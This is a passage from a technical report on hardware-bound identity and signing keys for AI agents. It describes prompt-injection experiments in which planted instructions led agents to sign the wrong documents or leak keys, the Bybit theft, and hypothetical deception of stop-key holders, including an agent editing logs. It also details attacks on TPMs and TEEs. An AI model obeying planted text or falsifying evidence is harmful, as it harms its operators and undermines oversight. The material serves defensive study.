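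4. After each task, Omega measures the user's request and the answer, combines them with the stored measurements and returns a signed report.

The researchers call the combined measurements a unified, attested agent identity. In their tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, 25.5 seconds in total. Attesting the user's input and the answer added only about 0.2 seconds, so reusing the earlier measurements saves most of the time.

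Bodea and colleagues used an automated proof tool to prove that if a report passes the checks, a genuine Omega system produced the answer. The proof assumes that the attestations from the processor and graphics processor work. The prototype lacked the hardware barrier meant to separate agents from the platform, and the researchers ran it without the measured start-up. They estimated that the barrier would slow tasks by at most 0.03%, but nobody has tested whether it would contain a hostile agent.

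A combined measurement identifies a configuration, so two copies of agent 17 with the same components would have the same measurement. An operator who needs to know which copy sent a request still has to give each copy its own key or number. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents that work together, similarly ties each session token to one running instance and cancels the token when that instance ends.

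### When an agent moves, changes or delegates

An agent that moves to another machine should get a new key. With SPIRE, the operator registers agent 17's program on the new machine, and the helper there issues a certificate with the same name and a different key. Services that recognise the name need no changes. The operator also has to remove the old entry. The old certificate can still remain valid for up to an hour after that, in SPIFFE's example, and until it expires two machines can act as agent 17.

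In Ganesan's design, an agent that moves from a laptop to the cloud gets a new key under a child mandate, a narrower version of the original. The laptop's key stays valid until its mandate expires or someone revokes it. If the move is permanent, the operator should revoke it at once.

Updates are harder because they raise the question of whether the result is still the same agent. The three systems treat a new model for agent 17 differently:

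- SPIRE keeps the name if the program still has the same user account and file path. It doesn't notice the change.
- Ganesan's mandate names the agent's key but not its model, so at level 2 the mandate stays in force. At level 3, the key becomes available only to software with an expected measurement, so an update to the measured software needs approval first.
- Omega's combined measurement changes, and anyone who checks it has to learn the new value.

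The operator could keep the agent's name through an update but issue a new credential only after checking the new software. A change of model should also prompt a review of the mandate, because its signer was judging what the old model could safely do. *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) proposes a way for an agent to prove with hardware evidence that it is running an authorised model and policy.

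A sub-agent should get its own key and less authority than its parent. If agent 17 may change two repositories until Friday, it could let a sub-agent read one of them until Wednesday. Under Ganesan's rules, a child mandate can't add services or actions, last longer than its parent mandate, or accept weaker key protection. The rules also require a separate attestation for every key in the chain.

These rules become harder to follow when an agent starts many sub-agents. Fifty sub-agents that each use four services need 200 keys. At the 341 milliseconds per RSA signature that Sambrook and Sovio measured, one TPM chip would take 68 seconds to sign the first logins. Ganesan also wants a named person to approve every credential but doesn't explain who would sign the sub-agents' mandates. If a person had to sign them all, most people would probably do so without reading them. If the parent agent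 could sign them, the person's approval would cover agents that didn't exist when they gave it.

Delegation between companies adds another problem, because both need matching records of who delegated what. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, found no widely adopted standard for such records.

### What the standards require

The IETF, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is furthest along. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a July 2026 draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues at companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, sets out how to apply existing standards to agents. It treats an agent as a workload that needs exactly one identifier, which can be a SPIFFE name, and short-lived credentials that the language model must not be able to access. The IETF's working group on workload identity adopted the draft and, according to the IETF's record, had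 replaced it by September with a new version under the group's own name.

The July draft does not require hardware keys. It says TPMs and similar hardware can make an agent's identity more trustworthy but are "not required for interoperability". It also lets each operator choose how to check an agent's software and surroundings.

Lombardo argues in *Assembly Required* that the field mostly needs to combine existing standards. He reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let programs log in with workload identities instead of static keys. That removes the static key as a target for theft, but the program's own key can still be stored in software.

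Individuals have submitted hardware-based proposals to the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft. Damodaran's is one. Drake (2026) proposes a registry of agents, modelled on the domain name system, in which registrars would verify hardware attestation. A third draft would use trusted hardware to tie a program's identity to an approved machine and location.

NIST and the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, are at an earlier stage. Ganesan lists a concept paper and a summary of public comments from a NIST project on the identity of software and AI agents, and Kurtz and Krawiecka expect the project to produce guidance on attestation. The FIDO Alliance has formed working groups on how agents authenticate and how people delegate purchases to them, but Ganesan cites no finished specification. For now, a company that wants hardware keys for its agents has to demand them itself.

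### Whether hardware binding is worth the cost

The most immediate drawback is reduced availability, because a key fixed to a TPM is lost with it. SPIFFE's example reduces this risk by running two independent SPIRE servers, and it suggests preparing a spare TPM in advance so that every machine already trusts it. The operator must list each machine on both servers, and a machine listed on just one works only partly, which is confusing. Because the certificates are short-lived, agents would lose their identities within an hour if both servers failed, and a server whose clock was a day wrong would issue certificates that others reject.

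Hardware attestation can also let services track a machine from one to another. Ganesan's separate keys make tracking harder, and sending a service only the assurance level reveals less about the machine. Ganesan considers this a partial solution and leaves stronger methods to future work. The people who sign mandates also lose some privacy, because the daemon's records tie each agent's actions to a named person.

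Dependence on vendors is hard to avoid. An owner can use their own list of TPMs instead of the manufacturer's certificate, but they still rely on the manufacturer to build the chips well. Level 3 depends on a few processor makers and cloud providers, and Omega currently needs both AMD and NVIDIA hardware. *AI Identity* describes a system called CrossGuard that lets protected environments on Intel and AMD processors verify each other. Companies could then mix suppliers, but they would have to trust both Intel and AMD.

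Hardware adds less protection than it first appears to. Ganesan reviews five incidents involving agents or developers' credentials and judges that the Agent Authenticator would have blocked three and contained two. In three of the five, narrow mandates and keeping secrets and rules outside the agent provide the protection. Hardware contributes directly in the other two, the Nx theft and the Shai-Hulud worm, which stole publishing tokens and used them from other machines. Even in those two, a daemon under a separate user account could have kept software keys from malicious code running with ordinary user rights.

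Hardware adds the most protection when an attacker gains administrator access or steals the disk. It also gives services evidence of how an agent's key is protected, instead of just the operator's word. The hardware is worth the expense when an agent publishes software or moves money. For an agent that reads public documents, a software key that expires within an hour is probably enough.

An operator with a limited budget should protect the issuer's key first, since a thief could use it to impersonate any agent. In SPIFFE's example, the SPIRE servers keep their signing keys in files on disk. These keys are considered disposable because the servers replace them every day, but a stolen copy could still work for up to 24 hours.

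## Misuse of a signing key by an agent that cannot copy it

An attacker who needs only one signature doesn't have to steal the key. Suppose an agent signs contracts with a key in an HSM, and an email it reads contains a planted instruction to sign a different contract. The agent opens a session, sends the hash of that contract and receives a valid signature, because the request passes all the HSM's checks.

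Computer scientists call this the confused-deputy problem. The deputy is a component with authority, such as permission to sign, that an attacker tricks into using that authority on the attacker's behalf. A hash does not show whether the operator wanted the signature. According to Sambrook and Sovio, moving a key into hardware changes the attacker's task from reading the key to convincing the agent to use it.

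### The Bybit theft

Attackers can trick people in the same way. On 21 February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion, the largest such theft recorded up to then. Bybit (2025) said that day that it had been making a scheduled transfer of ether, a digital currency, from an offline wallet. The attack had "masked the signing interface", so the signers saw something other than what they signed.

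Bybit's wallet was a smart contract, a program on the Ethereum blockchain, that released money only when at least three authorised signers approved. The signers reviewed each transaction on a website run by the wallet provider Safe, then signed it with a key in a hardware wallet, a small device that does not release its keys. According to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation, the attackers got in through a Safe developer's computer, and outside researchers found no flaw in Safe's smart contracts or source code. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

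Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reconstructed the attack in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The attackers had altered the website's code so that it behaved normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved the transfer, the altered code sent a different transaction to the signer's device, then restored the original details so that the next signer also saw a routine transfer. The signed transaction gave the attackers control of the wallet, and they took 401,347 ether and other assets.

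The wallet received the three valid signatures it required, but the signers all relied on the same website, so one change to it deceived all three. A quorum protects against this only if its members check the transaction independently.

The hardware wallets gave the signers a chance to notice. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, later said he had not checked the transaction on his Ledger device before signing, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. Checking might not have helped much. Rivas and colleagues found that a device able to display this type of message would have shown a different address and operation code, along with a long string that no person could read. Bybit had also approved a transaction with the same unusual operation code in January, so even a careful signer could have thought it was normal.

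According to Bybit (2026), the company had recovered about $48.4 million, or roughly 3% of the loss, by August 2026. Revoking a stolen key does not undo a signature that has already taken effect.

Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) lists the changes the company made after the theft. Security experts now supervise the whole approval process, and the company has adopted HSMs and multi-party computation, a way of producing threshold signatures. Splitting keys and storing them in HSMs makes them harder to copy, but the attackers hadn't copied any. The supervision addresses the actual failure if the supervisors don't rely on the same screen as the signers.

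### What hardware did and did not stop

Sambrook and Sovio tested the confused-deputy problem with AI agents. Each agent had tools for listing keys, reading files and signing, and a task such as reading a contract and signing it. The researchers planted instructions in the files to do something else, using wording from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for such attacks. They combined three tasks with four attacker goals to make 12 scenarios, and ran each scenario four times with each of three models, for 144 trials without the defence and 144 with it.

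The models were gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all told to follow every instruction they encountered. The researchers excluded a fourth model, Minimax-M27, from the main result because it followed the planted text in only 1 of 48 trials without the defence, which left almost nothing for the defence to prevent.

| Attacker's goal | Key storage in the baseline | Baseline successes | Successes under the full defence |
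|---|---|---|---|
| Have the agent sign a different document | Behind an HSM interface | 16 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Have the agent sign an extra document before its task | Behind an HSM interface | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Have the agent read out the private key | In an ordinary file | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| All goals | | 26 of 144 (18.1%) | 0 of 144 |

The 18.1% combines two different baselines. In the key-theft tests, the baseline agent could read the key from a file. In the unwanted-signature tests, the baseline already kept the key behind the HSM interface, and the researchers switched off only their own checks. Attacks obtained an unwanted signature in 18 of those 108 trials, or 16.7%. Moving the key into hardware therefore ended key theft in these tests, but the agent could still sign the wrong document.

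A model's resistance to leaking the key did not predict its resistance to signing the wrong document. Qwen never read out the key but signed the wrong document in 11 of 24 trials. DeepSeek read out the key in 6 of 12 trials but signed the wrong document in only 1 of 24. Testing a model only for key leaks could therefore mislead an operator about how safely it signs.

None of the 144 attack trials succeeded, which puts the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate at 2.6%. This bound is somewhat optimistic because the trials repeated the same 12 scenarios. How the defence works is better evidence than these trials that such attacks will fail.

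### Committing to a document in advance

A check that contains no AI, which Sambrook and Sovio call a payload commitment, stopped the unwanted signatures. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the operator hashes the approved document and registers the hash with a program that sits between the agent and the key device. If the approved contract hashes to 2790 and planted text leads the agent to request a signature on a contract that hashes to 1415, the program rejects the request in under a millisecond.

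The agent cannot change the commitment because it has no access to the tool that registers commitments. The timing is just as important, because the planted text could influence the agent's answer if the operator let it read its inbox and then asked it which document to commit. Each session holds one commitment at a time, and a new one replaces the old. A list of approved hashes would be more convenient, but it would let the agent sign a listed document at the wrong moment.

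Because the program checks only what the agent is about to sign, the source of the deception doesn't matter. The researchers also planted instructions in tool descriptions, as a malicious tool server could. Without the defence, gpt-oss signed the attacker's file in 9 of 9 trials, DeepSeek in 8 and Qwen in none. With a commitment in place, no attack succeeded against any of the three models.

The same idea could apply to other actions. For example, an operator could commit to the amount and recipient of a payment before an agent reads the invoice. But if someone altered the contract before the operator hashed it, and the operator didn't notice, the program would approve the altered version. An attacker who controlled the operator's computer could also register a hash they chose themselves.

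### When there is nothing to commit

An operator who asks an agent to find and fix a bug cannot hash the fix in advance, because it doesn't exist yet. The same goes for a request to "process my inbox and sign anything that needs signing". In such cases, Sambrook and Sovio's program sends each signing request to a person and refuses it if nobody answers in time.

In 60 tool-poisoning trials of this kind, attacks succeeded 56 times without the rule and never with it. However, no person took part. Attack requests expired unanswered, which counted as refusals, and in a separate test of legitimate work the software approved requests automatically. The experiment therefore shows that unapproved requests don't reach the key, but not whether a busy person would tell a malicious request from a legitimate one.

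The researchers also tested a small language model as a judge, with the commitment and the human check switched off. The judge compared the user's original request with the file name, size and other details of the proposed signature, but never saw the document's text. It stopped the attack in all 60 trials when the attacker's file had an unrelated name, but approved the signing request in all 60 when the name was plausible. In those trials, 44 attacks succeeded, compared with 45 without the judge. The rest failed because the agent did not carry them out.

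Sambrook and Sovio therefore do not rely on the judge for their security guarantee. It can block crude attacks, which reduces the number of requests that reach people, but it adds about a second to each signature and handles requests one at a time. With 20 agents signing at once, the average wait was about 24 seconds with the judge and 0.17 seconds without it.

The researchers ran all the attack trials on the HSM emulator, SoftHSMv2. They used a real TPM chip only to confirm that the system worked with it and to measure speed. Without the judge, a single signature took about 10 milliseconds with the emulator and 350 with the TPM. The researchers argue that the security results carry over to real chips because their checks run before a request reaches the key device. This argument is reasonable for unwanted signatures, since a real chip would sign the same hashes.

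The defence caused little trouble for legitimate work in a small test. All ten legitimate tasks that the models attempted under it went through.

### Quotas and narrow keys

A quota limits how many signatures a misled agent can obtain. In the experiments, each session allowed 15 signatures, and all 20 attempts to exceed the quota failed. A quota helps when each signature does a little harm, such as by approving a $149 refund. It would not have helped Bybit, where the attackers needed signatures on only one transaction.

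Giving each key a narrow scope limits what its signatures can do. In a 2025 incident that Ganesan describes, a malicious message in a public code repository led an agent to copy the contents of private repositories into a public one. The agent's login token gave it access to every repository its user could reach. A token for the public repository alone would have limited the attack to that repository. Ganesan's separate keys and signed mandates apply the same principle.

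An agent can still misuse a key with narrow permissions within those limits. For example, an agent allowed to publish one software package can publish a malicious version of it. Operators also tend to choose broad permissions because narrow ones interrupt work.

The system that receives the signature can also limit what a signature authorizes. Rivas and colleagues point out that Bybit mainly needed to transfer money but used a general-purpose wallet that let signers run arbitrary programs. A wallet that could only make transfers would have rejected the attackers' transaction even with three valid signatures. Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against set rules. But the attackers collected the signatures and submitted the transaction themselves, so the service would have to check the transaction before the signers approved it, or the wallet would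 have to require the service's approval.

### What the approver sees

Blind signing is approving data that the signer cannot read. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) names blind signing and the altered website as the two reasons the signers could not see what they were signing.

A trusted display is a screen that the key device itself controls, so malicious code on the computer cannot change what it shows. The device also has to translate the data to be signed into words. Ledger's *Clear Signing overview* describes a screen that shows what a transaction does, who receives what, and how much. Ledger has a commercial interest in this remedy because it sells such devices, but it has published an open standard, ERC-7730, for describing transactions in readable form.

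Translating a message into readable form is the harder part. Rivas and colleagues note that the message format Bybit's wallet used was meant to be readable, but it could not show what an instruction nested inside another meant. The attackers made their change in the nested instruction. A trusted display is therefore most useful when the messages are simple enough to show in full.

Approval on a phone has a similar weakness. In Ganesan's design, the person approving a risky action reads a summary of it, but the passkey signs a hash. If an attacker controlled the program that wrote the summary, the person could read about one action and sign another, as happened at Bybit. Ledger makes the same objection to custody products that add passkeys but show the transaction on an ordinary screen.

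An approval also has to cover content, which can change under the same name. Sambrook and Sovio cite a 2025 flaw in Cursor, an AI code editor. Cursor prompted the user to approve a tool's configuration once and then trusted it by name. An attacker could later replace the approved command with a malicious one without triggering another prompt.

### Approval fatigue

The main objection to human approval is that people who receive many harmless requests start approving them without reading. An attacker can exploit this by hiding a malicious request among ordinary ones or by causing a flood of requests. Sambrook and Sovio discuss this approval fatigue but do not measure it, and their prototype does not limit how many requests reach a person.

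If 1% of a busy agent's 5,000 daily signatures needed approval, its operator would get 50 requests a day. Someone responsible for 20 such agents would get 1,000, or one every 29 seconds of an eight-hour day, which is too little time for anyone to check a contract or a software change.

Repeated attempts make even a small error rate dangerous. If an approver wrongly accepts 2% of malicious requests, an attacker who can try 50 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of at least one success. Suspending the agent after five refusals lowers that chance to about 10%, but it also lets an attacker take the agent offline by deliberately triggering refusals.

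The better remedy is to ask people for fewer approvals. When the operator has already committed to a document, the system can sign it without another approval, which leaves people more time to review requests that nobody could foresee. For low-risk actions, the operator can also replace the approval step with a quota and a key restricted to those actions.

However, signers who receive fewer requests do not necessarily read them carefully. The attack on Bybit succeeded even though its signers were approving a very large transfer. The transfer was routine, and the text on a device's screen would have been hard to interpret. Signers who usually see unreadable data get used to approving it.

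### Deceiving the holder of a stop key

A stop key that never leaves its HSM can still sign a false order if someone deceives the officer who uses it. They can lie about the text of the order or the reason for it.

| Deception | Example | What could expose or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| False target or scope | The screen shows "halt agent 17", but the HSM signs an order for the whole fleet | A display on the key device that shows the full order |
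| Restart disguised as a stop | The officer believes the order halts agent 17, but it restarts agent 18 | Separate keys for stops and restarts |
| False reason for a stop | A forged alarm reports that agent 17 is attacking a customer | The customer's own logs, or a phone call to the customer |
| False reason for a restart | A log that agent 17 has edited shows that the fault is fixed | Evidence from systems that agent 17 cannot reach |

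An ordinary HSM receives only the hash of an order, so a screen attached to it could show the officer only hash digits such as "2790". The office needs a device that receives the whole order, displays it and computes the hash itself. A stop order is easier to display than Bybit's transactions were, because its target, scope, sequence number and time fit on a small screen in plain words.

Commitments need some adjustment for stop orders, because an emergency order contains the time and a sequence number, so the safety office cannot hash it weeks in advance. But the office can decide in advance which targets and scopes each key may sign for. For example, one officer's key might halt any single agent, while halting the whole fleet would require a second officer. An altered screen could then wrongly halt at most one agent for each order the officer signed.

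A trusted display shows an officer what he is signing, but it cannot show whether the reason for signing is true. An officer could read "halt agent 17" on the device and sign it because of an alarm that a competitor forged. Checking the alarm first takes time, and agent 17 may be doing serious damage meanwhile. The officer should therefore sign the halt first and investigate afterwards, unless a sudden halt would itself be dangerous.

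Signers usually have time to check a restart order. The office can write the order on a separate computer and give each signer the order's hash by another route, such as a phone call, before anyone opens the signing software. Each signer then compares that hash with the one on their own device. If Bybit's signers had done this, they would have seen that the hashes did not match.

The signers also need independent evidence that a restart is safe, because anyone who alters a shared dashboard can deceive them all. One signer could review the logs of outside services, another inspect the repaired machine, and a third speak to the engineers who fixed it.

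Frequent false alarms would weaken these checks. If agent 17 halted every week for no good reason, restarting it would become routine, and the officers might begin to sign without looking at the evidence. An attacker who could trigger false alarms could encourage this habit before the restart they needed approved. The office should therefore treat repeated false alarms as a security problem and find out what causes them.

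## Attacks on the chips, their firmware and their attestations

Bybit's signers misused key devices that were working as designed. Other attacks make the device itself fail, so that it leaks a secret or helps a forger pass off one machine as another. The risk to someone running AI agents depends largely on the access an attack needs. An agent with administrator rights could carry out a software attack from its own server, but most attacks on the hardware need a person to open the case.

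### A false key with a genuine certificate

The Trusted Computing Group publishes reference code that manufacturers can build into their TPMs, so one mistake in it can affect products from several companies. On 11 August 2026 the group disclosed two such mistakes that Intel researchers had found. Each lets someone with administrator rights enrol a false attestation key, kept in an ordinary file, as if it were inside the computer's TPM.

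Enrolment normally prevents this, because the TPM releases the verifier's secret only after checking that the attestation key the verifier named is loaded. The first flaw, CVE-2026-6726, defeats that check. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) traces it to the TPM's working memory, where keys share slots with unfinished hash calculations. An affected TPM does not erase a slot before reusing it, so the name of a removed key can remain there. The TPM may then use that name to identify the key as one it holds, although it has only ever received the public half.

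The forger uses the released secret to obtain a genuine certificate for the false key and can then write quotes himself. Suppose he has replaced the kernel on agent 17's server, so that its register holds 8 instead of the approved 27. He signs a quote for 27 with the false key, includes the verifier's nonce and passes every check. He can do this from any computer, because the key is in a file.

The flaw also affects other kinds of key. An agent identity key stored in a file could get a certificate stating that a TPM holds it. Under Ganesan's scheme, a service would then rate the key at level 2 instead of level 0 and might let the agent publish software with it.

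### Why certificate authorities could act first

TPM fixes reach computers slowly because the TPM's maker has to write them, the computer's maker has to package them, and the owner has to install them. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* shows that the company sent PC makers its first fixes on 8 May, three months before the disclosure. Some fixes for Pluton, a Microsoft security processor inside certain AMD chips, followed only in August.

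Owners of other hardware had less information. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies coordinate the disclosure of flaws, listed 37 vendors in *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026). On 12 August it listed AMD and Intel as affected and four others as unaffected. It did not know whether the remaining 31 were affected, among them AWS, Google and three makers of separate TPM chips. One of the four unaffected, libtpms, a software library for virtual TPMs, had fixed the first flaw years earlier, under a 2021 entry in the CVE list, but the fix evidently never reached the reference code.

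Certificate authorities could block the attack from all unpatched TPMs at once with a check on their own servers. When a TPM signs a statement about a key, the statement contains two identifiers. One depends only on the key, and the other also depends on the parent keys above it. The two always differ for a key inside the TPM but are identical for an outside key, even when the TPM has the flaw. A certificate authority can therefore block the attack by rejecting every statement whose identifiers match.

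The older enrolment procedure returns only the secret, without an authenticated statement about the attestation key, so the certificate authority has to change procedures. The group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware* describes a replacement in which the authority encrypts a temporary key to the endorsement key, and the TPM uses that temporary key to authenticate a statement about the attestation key. The exchange can also show which firmware the TPM is running. Authorities that have to keep the old procedure can change a label in the encrypted package so that only a patched TPM can open it, but machines still waiting for the patch then cannot enrol.

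### A secret that leaks through timing

The second flaw, CVE-2026-6727, is in how the reference code decrypts RSA messages. The decryption time depends slightly on the message's contents. An administrator who submits many altered copies of an encrypted message and times the responses can work out the original message. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026), this exposes enrolment secrets and private keys encrypted for transfer to the TPM.

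The attack recovers messages encrypted to the endorsement key but does not extract the key from the TPM. A forger who recovers the secret from a single enrolment package can return it to the verifier and receive a certificate for a false attestation key, as with the first flaw.

The attacker needs about one decryption per bit, so a 2,048-bit message takes about 2,048 decryptions, or 205 seconds on a TPM that takes 100 milliseconds for each. For such a TPM, the Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) suggests that the verifier reject any answer that takes longer than 100 seconds, by which time the attacker has less than half the bits. Sending several challenges at once makes the attack take even longer.

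A deadline is a stopgap, and setting one requires knowing how fast each TPM model is. The group's main advice is to stop trusting RSA endorsement keys and use elliptic-curve ones, which don't have this flaw. TPMs for PCs have had to support elliptic curves since 2015, and certificates for elliptic-curve endorsement keys have been required since 2020. The new enrolment procedure alone would not be enough, because with an RSA endorsement key the temporary key is sent with the same leaky encryption.

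In 2019 Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues disclosed TPM-Fail, a timing leak that exposed private signing keys in Intel's firmware TPM and a separate chip from STMicroelectronics. Some elliptic-curve signatures took slightly less time than others, and an attacker could calculate the key from the differences. An attacker on the same machine could recover a key from the Intel TPM in 4 to 20 minutes. The researchers also recovered a remote-access server's key over a fast network in about five hours. Intel issued new firmware, and STMicroelectronics issued a corrected version of its chip. The flawed version had passed a security certification.

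### Enrolling agents again

The August 2026 patches do not remove a false key that someone has already enrolled. The key is in a file outside the TPM, and its certificate stays valid until it expires or the authority revokes it. For TPMs with the timing flaw, the group therefore strongly recommends revoking all attestation keys after the update and issuing new certificates. The same reasoning applies to the first flaw wherever the authority used the old procedure.

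An operator with a fleet of agents should change the certificate authority's procedure first, so that a forger can't enrol again during the clean-up. The operator should then update the TPMs, create new attestation keys, and finally issue new certificates for every agent identity key that an old attestation key attested. The last step is nearly automatic in a SPIRE-style system with one-hour certificates, but if a mandate ties an agent's key to a service for six months, someone has to find and replace it.

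Some TPMs also accept older firmware after an update, which would bring the flaws back. The Trusted Computing Group therefore advises checking the TPM as often as practical. The group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025) describes how newer TPMs can make this easier by proving cryptographically which firmware they are running. Previously, administrators could only assume that the TPM was running the expected version.

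### Restoring an old copy of a TPM's state

Unlike a separate TPM chip, a firmware TPM has no permanent memory of its own, so it encrypts its state and saves it on the mainboard's flash chip, next to the code that starts the computer. An attacker who opens the case cannot read or alter this state, but he can copy it and write the old copy back later. Unless the computer detects the replacement, the TPM resumes from the earlier state.

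In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) tried this on nine computers at the Technical University of Berlin. Seven detected a simple restoration and reset their TPMs, which made the old keys unusable. The other two, both AMD desktops, accepted the old copy.

Four of the seven had flash chips with counters that can only go up. The TPM's state has to match the counter, much as a stop order has to carry a number higher than the last. The researchers defeated this protection on two laptops by placing a small circuit board between the processor and the flash chip:

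- On an HP laptop with an AMD processor, the firmware tells the counter to rise but never checks that it did. The board blocked the instruction and reported success.
- On a Framework laptop with an Intel processor, the flash chip came from Winbond. A brief drop in its supply voltage made it reveal the key that authenticates counter values, and with that key the board could report any value. Intel's firmware derives the same key at every start, so one leak was enough.

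The researchers used the restored state to guess PINs. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, can ask for a PIN before the computer starts, and the TPM limits wrong guesses. Microsoft's documentation gives the limit as 32, after which the TPM allows one more guess every 10 minutes. At that rate, trying all million six-digit PINs would take about 19 years. Each restoration on the Framework laptop gave the researchers 32 more guesses. They made 34.1 guesses a minute, including restarts, so trying every PIN would take about 20 days.

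Both figures are calculations. In the test, the researchers had chosen the PIN and started close enough to reach it on the 236th guess, after just under seven minutes. The laptop's actual limit was two hours per guess, stricter than the documented one, and guessing at that rate could have taken 228 years.

AMD has confirmed the fault in its firmware and plans fixes for most of the affected chips between November 2026 and February 2027, according to The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026). Winbond told the researchers it was evaluating the problem and a possible new chip design, but gave no date. Werling and colleagues suggest that Intel return to the timer-based protection on its older machines, which withstood their simple restoration. Longer PINs help immediately, since using eight digits instead of six extends the 20 days to about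 six years.

### What else depends on the saved state

Nobody extracted a key from a TPM in these tests. The key that leaked from the Winbond chip only authenticates the flash chip's counters. The TPM released the disk key after receiving the correct PIN, as it is designed to do. A long random password would also protect an agent identity key from this attack, because 34 guesses a minute is too slow to find it, even with unlimited guesses.

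A TPM has to store more than the guess limit between starts, so the next table applies the same attack to other uses. Werling and colleagues tested the first row, and the other rows follow from what a TPM saves.

| Use of a firmware TPM | What an older copy could undo |
|---|---|
| Short PIN or password on a key | The count of wrong guesses |
| Policy kept in the TPM's memory | The change that locked out an old kernel |
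| Counter for stop orders or permits | The record of which numbers the machine has accepted |
| Clearing the TPM before a sale | The destruction of the seed behind the old owner's keys |
| Key fixed to the TPM | Nothing; the key still cannot leave |
| Quote of the boot registers | Nothing; the registers start afresh each time |

The third row matters most for expiring permits. If a server records used permits in its firmware TPM, that record is safe only as long as the owner doesn't open the case, and the owner has a reason to reuse old permits. Requiring each permit to be issued in response to a fresh nonce avoids the problem.

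A separate TPM chip keeps its state inside, but its wires to the processor are exposed. An attacker can listen on them for secrets that the TPM releases. The attacker can also reset the chip while the computer keeps running, which returns the register to 00, and then send it the measurements of approved software. In the toy example, sending 41 and 68 produces 27 whatever kernel is running. A quote would then look correct, and agent 17's key would work if its policy required only 27. Requiring a password as well would stop someone who had only stolen the server. Stopping an owner who knows the password requires a different defense, such as a TPM inside the processor, which an attacker cannot reset separately from the processor.

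### Taking the keys themselves

Some of the Berlin researchers had previously broken into a firmware TPM. *faulTPM* (2023) describes how they used precisely timed voltage drops to make AMD's security processor accept altered firmware. They could then extract the secret that protects the TPM's saved state and use it to read everything the TPM stored, including keys that needed a PIN.

The attack worked on AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors and required several hours of physical access to the machine and about $200 of equipment, according to TechSpot's *Researchers fully compromise AMD fTPM, confirming voltage fault injection vulnerability*. On the older Zen 1 and Zen+ chips, a simpler attack uses a flaw in code that no update can change. AMD rates the problem as high severity in *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection* and notes that exploiting it requires specialised hardware and physical access. The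 researchers advised protecting disks with a strong passphrase, which doesn't depend on the TPM keeping a secret.

In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on devices made to protect keys. He measured the radio waves an Infineon chip gave off while signing and calculated the private key from them. The attack required roughly €11,000 of equipment and a few minutes of access to the device with its casing open. The faulty code was in YubiKeys, Yubico's YubiHSM 2 and Infineon's TPMs, and had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 security certifications.

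Yubico replaced the code in devices it made from 2024 on, but its security keys do not accept firmware updates, so owners of older ones had to buy new ones or accept the risk. The risk was small for an agent identity key in a locked server room. It is greater for a stop key on a smart card or USB device that an officer carries home, because an attacker could more easily take the device for a few hours and return it without the officer noticing.

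### Reading the memory bus

Trusted execution environments protect an agent's program and data as well as its key. The processor encrypts the program and data before writing them to the server's ordinary memory chips. In 2025, three groups of researchers attacked the memory bus, the wires between the processor and those chips.

The first two attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a board costing about $50 to redirect memory accesses while the server ran. It defeated protections on Intel and AMD processors. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, recovered an Intel attestation key by passively observing memory traffic.

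TEE.fail, which many of the WireTap researchers presented in October 2025, extended the listening attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The attack works because the processors, to save time and space, always turn the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. A listener can't read the text but can see when a value repeats, and the repetitions during a signature reveal the signing key. The equipment cost under $1,000. The attacker also needs administrator rights on the host, which the server's owner already has.

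The researchers obtained attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. With one of these keys, an attacker can sign evidence that an agent is running inside a protected environment when it is running outside one. The researchers also used forged Intel evidence to bypass NVIDIA's protections for AI workloads on graphics processors. In Ganesan's scheme, the forger could claim level 3, the highest, for an agent with no protection.

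Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their designs resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position on a different physical attack in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it released extra protections against that attack in December 2025. A lasting fix for TEE.fail would be memory encryption that produces different ciphertext each time it encrypts the same data, which is slower and requires new processors.

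The risk of someone eavesdropping on a server's memory depends on who has physical access to the server. A company that rents machines from a large cloud provider can reasonably expect guards and cameras to keep strangers away from the memory slots, but it still has to trust the provider's staff. A regulator that relies on attestation from machines held by a hostile owner has no such protection. Eavesdropping on the server's memory does not reveal keys stored in a separate TPM or HSM.

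These environments also have software flaws, which their makers can patch. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD together disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, including critical ones in the software for TDX, Intel's technology for isolating virtual machines. A verifier should therefore check the version of an environment's own software before releasing a key to that environment.

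### A genuine machine that answers for a false one

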